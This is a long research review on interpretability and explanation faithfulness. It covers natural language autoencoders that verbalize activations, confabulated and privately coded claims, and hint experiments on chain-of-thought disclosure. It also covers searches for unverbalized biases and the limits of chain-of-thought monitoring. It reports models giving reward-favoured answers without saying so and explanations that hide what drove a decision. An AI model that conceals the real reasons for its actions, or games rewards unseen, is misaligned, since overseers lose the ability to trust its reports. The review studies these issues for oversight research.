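Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had a smaller Claude model check each claim in the resulting texts against the passage. About 64 percent of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually near misses. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not include.

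The researchers also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, and the gap did not grow during training, so the reconstructor evidently relies on the meaning of the texts more than on odd wording. This is little evidence that the texts are true, because a false claim also keeps its meaning when it is reworded or translated.

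Deleting claims one at a time is a more direct test. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld think the results reflect closeness to the passage's subject more than truth. Naming the wrong Korean king still points the reconstructor toward Korean history, so it is more useful than a claim about baking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, when it should have fallen if training rewarded truth.

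Their best evidence comes from editing the texts and watching the model. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The texts at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. Let Δ be the difference between the two reconstructions. They added it to the model's activation h at that one point:

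new h = h + α × |h| × Δ ÷ |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the change. With α large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were nonsense. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

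An edit that mentions mice might simply make the model more likely to write about mice. Another experiment avoids this problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's texts and applied the difference to the model, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no number, so it must have affected something earlier in the process. But the setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behavior through Anthropic's public service.

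Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but not that the texts describe them correctly. They object that the model might respond to the edit much as it would to a new instruction, whether or not the state was a belief about rewards. This seems to be a fair objection to the word "belief". Still, these experiments test something that reconstruction does not, because the prediction could have failed. They support only the edited claims, which were a small part of each text.

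### Carthage and the false start

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses a study in which Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much the finished texts depend on the summaries that start the training. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed what Claude wrote in the summaries.

In one experiment, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato is said to have ended his speeches. The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to everything, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. It took up space in texts limited to 150 tokens and could not help to rebuild any particular activation, because it was the same for all of them.

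Next, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, where it was harder to separate from the useful content. The share of texts that mentioned Carthage fell to 9 percent after 100 steps and 0.6 percent after 200. At the end, only 2 of 1,000 texts mentioned it, and neither expressed fondness for it.

Training is evidently good at removing useless content. To test whether it also removes false content, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to fill the summaries with false statements about the passages. They trained one autoencoder on these summaries and another on normal ones, then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in the texts the two autoencoders produced. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage, because nobody knows what is true of the computation itself.

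| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start nearly matched the normal one at reconstruction, though 99.3 percent of its claims remained implausible. As the normal one improved at reconstruction, its claims became less likely to be true. Someone who saw only the final reconstruction scores, 0.70 and 0.68, could not tell that one system's claims were about ten times as likely to be true as the other's.

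Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations, which could both be right. First, a few true fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude tried to make everything false, it usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The part of a text about the last word matters most for reconstruction, and an autoencoder whose summaries contained only that part reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese fishing villages when a passage is about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn that Portuguese fishing villages indicate a passage about textiles.

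The researchers studied one small, fairly old model and trained on 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's setup for the same model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more true claims than either of theirs but had a lower reconstruction score, about 0.61, so this comparison gives little support for using the score as a measure of truth.

### Texts that are useful and mostly false

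Other open models show a similar pattern. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They combined false or unsupported claims and writing defects into one index, which rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Anthropic, by contrast, found a flat rate for the Claude models. Differences between the models, the training and the AI judges could all contribute to this disagreement.

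Lek and colleagues also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The passage did not support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' output. Some unsupported claims may be reasonable guesses about how the passage continues, so these figures are not rates of outright error.

The same texts were surprisingly informative. An AI judge that saw only the text answered 79 to 86 percent of questions about the passage correctly, and picked the real continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. A text can be informative even when its details are wrong. For example, one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the verbalizer's text contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader would learn that the passage gave someone's real name, but would get the name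 wrong. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, a March 2026 report by Chalnev on an independently developed version of the method, similarly describes the outputs as mostly guesses about the surrounding text.

A different reward can reduce the problem. In ordinary training, the reconstructor makes a single best guess, so true information in a text can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that narrows this to east or west is informative, but it doesn't improve the best single guess, because the average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. Lek and colleagues' *Flow-NLA* instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help remove the noise, including by ruling out north and south.

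With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 83.7 to 71.9 percent on Qwen, from 77.8 to 60.8 percent on Gemma and from 81.3 to 72.8 percent on Apertus. The texts remained about as useful. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which is not surprising, because this reward also favors anything that helps predict the activation.

Developers can instead reward accuracy directly. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 forum post, describes adding a fact-checking reward when training on one model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The reward reduced false names while preserving the information that reconstruction needs. The check looks only for exact matches, and it works because the original passage is available. Developers have no such passage for checking a claim about what the model intends.

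### Flipping one claim at a time

Claims about the input at least allow a precise test of what the reconstructor uses. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims to false alternatives, such as a different place or date, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The score is 0 when a reconstruction is no closer to the right activation than to an unrelated one, and 1 when it is perfect. For a text z and a version z′ with one claim flipped,

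dependence on the claim = score(z) − score(z′)

Dingeto counts a claim as *grounded* if flipping it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. The reconstruction depends on grounded claims, but they can still be false.

Anthropic's released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on this scale, but of 1,517 specific claims in its texts, only 2.1 percent were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 1.6 percent at a stricter threshold of 0.10 and 4.2 percent at a looser one of 0.02. The test worked only if the edits were small. The first AI model Dingeto used to make them often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded.

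The score depended on the text's gist. Paraphrasing the text preserved 89 percent of the score, but hiding its content words left only 4 percent. This fits Anthropic's results with paraphrase and translation, and explains why a text can pass those tests even if most of its details are wrong.

The 2 percent figure is a lower bound because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related check on a topic that Dingeto knew to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28 percent of the time. Many details may also be missing from the activation itself. After correction for chance, simple classifiers recovered specific facts from it with about 6 percent accuracy and the gist with about 18 percent. If so, the verbalizer is making up the missing details, rather than misreporting them, because it has learned to write texts that contain details.

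### Private codes and an independent reader

Dingeto found a worse failure in small models trained from scratch on invented stories. Each story filled in the same template, so the correct description was always known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. Dingeto read the activation after the model had processed the name, place and object, but before it reached the activity and the ending. The verbalizer's text scored 0.94:

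| Detail | Story | Verbalizer's text | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false details and hardly at all on the one true detail. "Paint" cannot be a garbled report of the activity, because the model had not yet processed that part of the story. The verbalizer and reconstructor apparently used these words as signals for something else. Dingeto calls this a *private code*, which resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. It appeared in all five runs with standard training.

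Translation might not expose such a code. If "market" stands for the forest, its French equivalent could too. A better test is to replace the reconstructor with one that has never been given this verbalizer's texts. When Dingeto did this, the share of coded details that were grounded fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded. If the new reconstructor had simply been less accurate, fewer of them should have been grounded too.

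Evidence of private codes in released autoencoders is mixed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* swapped the reconstructors of the Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B systems and used each to help pick out true statements about a conversation from the other verbalizer's texts. On Qwen's texts, the outside reconstructor did as well as the original. On Gemma's, the original did better in one version of the test, which suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor share some private code. But neither system was good at the task even with its own reconstructor, so private codes are not the main reason these texts mislead people.

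### Training the model to keep chosen content readable

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, but it only learned to package its sentences differently. The remedy that worked changes the model under study instead. While that model trains, small *auxiliary predictors* try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their errors count against it:

total loss = ordinary prediction loss + w × auxiliary predictors' loss

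In the method Dingeto calls RECAP, the number w sets how much the chosen facts count toward the total. The model can lower the total by keeping those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. Auditors read the facts with new classifiers trained afterward, to make sure the model has not just adapted to its own predictors.

In the story models, new classifiers could then identify all the chosen facts. New autoencoders described these facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared in any of five runs, but the ordinary prediction loss rose by 0.001 nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits).

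The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real language model. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to track which ones had appeared recently. When the verbalizer mentioned one of these words, it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. Given one true and one false mention, the classifiers scored the true one higher about 96 percent of the time, so an auditor would do better to use the classifiers' scores than to read the texts.

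Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced true words with false ones, choosing the false word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 percent of the penalty for a random false word. The classifiers still ranked true words above the false ones 95 percent of the time, while classifiers on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

Keeping 64 words readable increased the loss by 0.010 nats, which could be zero given the uncertainty, but keeping 512 words readable increased it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the auxiliary predictors, although using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. Nobody has tested the method on a model close to the size of current ones, and most of the results come from single training runs.

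RECAP also requires somebody to choose the content in advance, a problem that autoencoders were supposed to avoid. On words that Dingeto had not chosen, the classifiers did no better than those on an ordinary model. A lender that chose income, debts and employment could check every statement about them and still learn nothing about writing style. The model also may not use a fact that can be read from it. When Dingeto altered the stored content, the model's behavior barely changed.

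### Reading for themes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for themes rather than trusting single claims, and giving more weight to a claim that recurs in the texts for several neighboring tokens. When they compared the texts for the last ten tokens of each passage, the recurring claims were more likely to be true. They mainly treat the texts as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods. For example, they found the mistranslated training data by following up on the texts about the supposedly Russian user.

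How well this works depends on how similar the competing hypotheses are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measured this with 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. An AI judge had to pick a true description of a conversation from a set that also contained up to eight false ones, each with only one or two claims changed. Some false descriptions give themselves away, so the paper compares the judge's score with what it achieved using a text from the wrong conversation:

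gain = (score − score with the wrong text) ÷ (1 − score with the wrong text)

A gain of 0 means the text did not help, and a gain of 100 percent means it led to a perfect score. With the verbalizer's texts, the judge's gain was 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. With the conversation itself, it was 92 to 100 percent. The texts helped much more when the false descriptions came from entirely different conversations. For Qwen, the methods of using the activation or its text then produced gains of 58 to 74 percent.

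There is real support for reading the texts for themes, but themes are often too coarse for the questions auditors ask. "The model thinks the user is Russian" is easy to distinguish from most other explanations, but "the model is judging the applicant's employment" and "the model is judging the applicant's writing" are both about a loan application, and a reader might not be able to tell from the texts which is right.

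The paper also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which could not be determined from the conversation. The researcher checked by rerunning the model without the hint. A simple classifier could find this information in the activation, but the verbalizer's texts never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information. An auditor who took the missing mention as evidence that the hint had no effect would have been wrong in many cases.

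Šekrst and Geld's main objection to the defenders' advice is that other methods are least available where people most need them. The researchers could look for the mistranslated data because it existed whether or not anyone had read the texts, but a hidden aim may leave nothing similar to find. Even the evidence that Opus 4.6 recognized tests is ambiguous. The state became less active when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, but this would also have happened if it merely responded to artificial-looking prompts.

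The objection is weaker when people can experiment on the behavior itself. If a verbalizer's texts kept mentioning slang in rejected applications, the lender could rewrite a few hundred letters and see whether the decisions changed. The experiment would test that claim directly, even if most of the other claims in the texts were false. But when a model might behave well only until some rare opportunity arises, nobody may know which experiment to run, and a good reconstruction score is not a substitute for one.

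## Whether stated reasons name what moved the decision

A lender that rewrites letters to test a verbalizer's claims can use the same results to check the reasons its model gives in its own words. A language model can give reasons in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, or in a *post-hoc explanation*, which it writes when someone asks it to justify an answer it has already given. Only the chain of thought can affect the decision, because the model processes that text before it answers.

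That doesn't make the chain of thought a full record of the decision. The network does a great deal of computation for every word it writes. Ordinary training rewards good answers, whether or not the text before them mentions everything that influenced them.

### Planted hints

Researchers usually test this by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

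Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all of which favored the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. One hint only reordered the options. The other five were text and changed an answer 10,276 times.

Young then checked the chains of thought in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The second used a keyword search and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of AI judges.

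| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
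| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of a professor, even when the chain of thought goes on to give other grounds for the same answer. This affects every number of this kind, because a chain of thought can mention a factor without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

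By Sonnet's count, the models' rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader standard, and that the model may have changed. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Quoting a single rate as a model's faithfulness therefore makes little sense.

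Whether someone can see a hint's influence also depends on which part of the output they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 hint-influenced cases by where the model mentioned the hint. The model mentioned it only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, in both the reasoning and the final answer in 32.4 percent, in neither in 11.8 percent, and only in the answer in 0.5 percent. These counts also rely on keywords, so they overstate how often the reasoning admitted an influence. Still, an auditor who can read the reasoning is clearly better able to detect the influence than a customer who sees only the answer.

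### Accuracy from 70 to 79 percent

Hint experiments work only if models are misled by the hints, and better models are misled less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids this problem by measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions.

The researchers drew questions from seven data sets covering health, business and ethics, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon quit. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Five other AI models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar question was a real case from the same data set that differed in at most two features. The full test used 18 models and 7,000 such pairs of questions.

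The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, they add 0.09 out of a possible 0.30. The gain is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations remove 30 percent of the observers' errors. A negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered their accuracy.

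All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11 to 37 percent. Gains by subject ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on diabetes. Part of the shortfall comes from models that answer the same question differently each time, since no explanation could make those answers predictable. But this accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models checked. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6 percent, and an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8 percent.

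An explanation might help just because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
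| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were always better than another model's, even when the other model was stronger. This is evidence that models can report something about themselves that an outsider can't infer from the answer. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and a model given only the decision would have produced roughly nine tenths of the gain.

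In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that the benefit also depends on the observer. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge and altered them in several ways. Chains of thought raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points, and post-hoc explanations raised it by 31.5. A stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6 points, because it could predict more without help. The best way of altering the questions also differed between the judges. Whether the model wrote its reasons before or after answering made almost no difference, at least for prediction.

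### The four pedestrians

Averages can hide bad failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was highest for very small models and about 6 to 9 percent for the leading ones.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

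The principle of not acting correctly predicts only the first choice, while "spare the women" predicts both. The explanation was coherent and would have satisfied many readers, but it had no variable for gender.

This example is atypical. In the data on income, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing sex, race or age did not. The researchers conclude that most failures reflect difficulty describing how relevant factors combine, not an attempt to conceal social bias.

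A high gain does not show that an explanation's vocabulary is complete. Suppose an observer can predict 70 percent of the invented lender's decisions without an explanation. The model then explains that it approves people with steady jobs. Among ordinary applicants, this rule predicts 90 percent of decisions correctly, so the gain is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67 percent. That is far higher than the gain for any model in the study, even though the explanation omits the only factor that mattered.

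Using real cases keeps the test realistic, but it worsens this problem by preserving the correlations that let one variable stand in for another. The researchers also generated their questions by filling in templates from a table, so every applicant or patient was described in the same style, and the test could not have revealed whether writing style affected a model's decisions.

### Looking for factors that nobody mentioned

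Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, search for omitted factors directly. They call a factor an *unverbalized bias* if it systematically changes a model's decisions and the chain of thought rarely cites it. By "bias" they mean any systematic effect, fair or unfair. Their procedure is automatic and needs no access to the model's internals:

1. It groups the applications by similarity into ten clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might plausibly affect a decision. It does not see what the audited model decided.
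2. For each factor, the language model writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. An AI judge discards factors whose edits would change something else as well. This eliminated 42 percent of the candidates.
3. The audited model decides the original applications. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30 percent of its responses, the procedure drops that factor.
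4. The audited model decides both edited versions of many applications. The procedure looks for pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails.
5. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30 percent of those pairs, the procedure drops it. Otherwise it tests whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold when there are more candidates.

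Suppose a lender's model decides 2,500 pairs of applications, each with a formal and an informal version. In 150 pairs it approves only the formal version, and in 40 only the informal one. Formal style therefore raises the approval rate by (150 − 40) ÷ 2,500, or 4.4 percentage points. If style made no difference, each of the 190 pairs with different decisions would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split of 150 to 40 would be about as surprising as 150 heads in 190 coin tosses.

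Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table lists the factors that increased a candidate's chances but were not mentioned enough in the models' reasoning.

| Task | Factor | Models affected | Increase in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female candidate | 5 | 2.8–5.1 points |
| Hiring | Name associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7–5.1 points |
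| Hiring | Ability to speak Spanish | 1 | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 points |
| Loans | Proficient English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 points |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 points |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 points |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 points |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 points |
| Admissions | Minority race or name | 4 | 2.6–5.8 points |

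The result on formal tone is a real but much milder case of what the invented lender did. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved loan applications more often when they were formally written, and rarely gave tone as a reason. Earlier researchers had manually tested for and found effects of gender and race in hiring, but nobody had thought to test for tone.

A factor that an explanation leaves out can affect a decision by changing how the model weighs the factors it does name. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Both chains of thought discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but it was an insurmountable problem in the rejection and was outweighed by good credit in the approval. A reader of either text would conclude that the decision depended on debt.

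To test the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to favor certain applicants, either secretly or openly. The procedure found 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It discards doubtful edits and borderline effects, so it probably misses some real biases.

Under the 30 percent threshold, a model could cite a factor in only 35 percent of the decisions that factor changed and still not be counted as having an unverbalized bias. Dismissing a factor also counts as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unverbalized biases, partly because it often mentioned demographics, and in loan cases it added that they were irrelevant. If such a factor did change the decision, the procedure would count a false denial as disclosure. The method also cannot find factors that no person or model has proposed.

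### Changing one factor and asking again

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) compares a model's decision and rationale before and after a single edit. The models decided whether to launch a system, such as one for hospital triage. They could first inspect evidence about its safety, though this usually lost them points. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and canceling earned nothing. The models gave a rationale of a few sentences for each decision.

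Tafveez took cases in which GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the inspection, changed one factor in the scenario, and recorded whether the model now inspected and whether its new rationale mentioned that factor. Ranges in the table cover all four models, except in the last row, which covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Change to the scenario | Decisions that flipped | New rationales that mentioned the factor |
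|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| Possible problems become more severe | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| A report to search for replaces scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| The chance of a problem rises to 70 percent | 30% | 92–97% |

The models' stated reasons often named cost and severity, which strongly affected their decisions. They named the form of the evidence much less often, though it also changed many decisions. Some of this gap may come from the wording of the scenarios. A price is easy to mention, but a model given only the new version has no particular reason to mention that the evidence is in a report. Tafveez also had to reword other parts of the scenario to make this change, so the report itself may not explain every changed decision.

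The last row shows the opposite mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always mentioned the probability, but raising it usually didn't change the decision. This is weaker evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because a person can honestly consider a factor and find that it doesn't change their decision. But in this case it probably should have. If every problem led to a failed launch, inspecting would save an average of 150 × p points, where p is the chance of a problem. That is 15 points at 10 percent and 105 at 70 percent, and the highest fixed deduction for an inspection was 60. A model that decided by expected value would therefore start inspecting as the probability rose, unless it assumed that most problems were harmless.

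Tafveez chose cases in which each edit was likely to matter, so the flip rates show what can change a decision, but not how often it does. The comparison within each row is more informative because an auditor can use it to catch both errors: a rationale that omits a factor that affects the decision, and a rationale dominated by a factor that doesn't.

### Training models to disclose

If people can measure whether a rationale names an influential factor, they can also reward rationales that do. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tried this on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers inserted text into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report could change the answer from "to be helpful"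 to "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the answer changes and leave it out otherwise.

The model therefore earned a reward when its explanation mentioned an insertion that changed the answer, or left out one that didn't. A model that mentioned every insertion would be right only half the time, because the researchers used equal numbers of each kind.

The measure of success was the correlation between influence and mention. If a model mentions 80 percent of the insertions that influenced its answer and 20 percent of those that did not, the correlation is 0.6. The models' correlations were near zero before training. Afterward, they were 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random words, and 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen with suggestions such as "my teacher believes the answer is A". The improvement carried over to data sets the models had not seen in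 training, where the best score was 0.69.

In another experiment, researchers trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but when they explained their answers, they often still claimed that the word had made no difference.

Disclosure did not carry over well to new kinds of factor. Training on random words slightly improved Llama's disclosure of user suggestions, to a correlation of 0.18, but did not improve Qwen's. Training on suggestions did not improve either model's disclosure of random words.

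Before training began, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the answers, and they did not update these records as the models changed. Some of the apparent gain in the scores may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records. The explanations also became shorter, especially those that left out the insertion.

### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit explanations that language models give of themselves. Most of these are counterfactual tests, an approach that researchers developed for simpler systems, and Herrewijnen and colleagues see three problems with it:

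- A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be a matter of chance.
- Tiny edits can change an answer. Removing a comma may do it, and nobody would expect an explanation to mention the comma.
- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. It may, for instance, go on calling a review positive after someone has deleted every positive word. Edited text may also look unnatural and cause odd behavior, such as a refusal.

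The first two objections count against tests that rely on a single run or a single edit. They are much weaker against the procedure of Arcuschin and colleagues, which requires a consistent effect across hundreds or thousands of applications. Random sensitivity to commas would flip decisions in both directions about equally, so it would be unlikely to produce such an effect.

The third objection is harder to answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* raises a version of it too, noting that changing one medical detail at a time can produce patients who could not exist. It uses real cases instead, but this brings back the correlations that hid the lender's omitted factor. Testers seem to face a trade-off between realistic cases, in which factors stay correlated, and edited cases, which separate the factors but may be inputs the model would never receive.

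Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has any access to the process behind its answers. The small but consistent advantage of models' own explanations is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Reports about internal states look less reliable. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and asked them to rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool did nothing, but its description said it would restore "equilibrium". After using it, the models rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing. Whether the ratings were inaccurate or the description had changed whatever they measured, they were a poor guide to how the task was going.

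Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people act. They still want explanations to be faithful, because acting on an unfaithful one isn't safe.

### When the model needs its reasoning

AI companies already use automatic monitors to check chains of thought for signs of misbehavior. Defenders of this practice reasonably reply to the hint experiments that most of the questions were easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning, so its chain of thought may have justified a choice it had already made. According to Emmons and colleagues (2025), a model that needs its chain of thought to reach an answer has to write down the important steps.

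In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested this reply on difficult classification tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's record. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they considered only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one item from the record and sampled at least 1,000 new chains of thought for the cases they scored.

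The minimum share of correct answers that an item influenced is

(accuracy with the item − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the item

Suppose a model is right 50 percent of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40 percent when it doesn't. Then sex influenced at least 0.10 ÷ 0.50, or 20 percent, of its correct diagnoses when the record gives sex. If the reasoning uses sex as a reason in only 2 percent of those correct diagnoses, it discloses the influence in at most a tenth of the cases where it should.

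For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of correct thyroid diagnoses, and a record entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason. Many repeated the whole record at the start, but the researchers did not count repetition as giving a reason. The results are evidence that a necessary chain of thought can omit an important factor. They are not evidence of wrongdoing, since considering a patient's sex may be good medicine.

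The patient's sex seems to influence the answer mostly by changing what the model writes about other things, rather than being added separately after it has reasoned about hormone levels. Bürger and colleagues tested this with reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex. They found the point where it had settled on an answer, inserted the missing item into the record, and asked for the answer immediately. This produced only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. Claude Sonnet 4's two views of the same debt may be another case where a detail changed the answer by changing the reasoning.

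Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. They still expect monitoring to work for anything that requires many consecutive steps of reasoning. A plan to sabotage a program may require that many steps, but a preference for formal letters doesn't.

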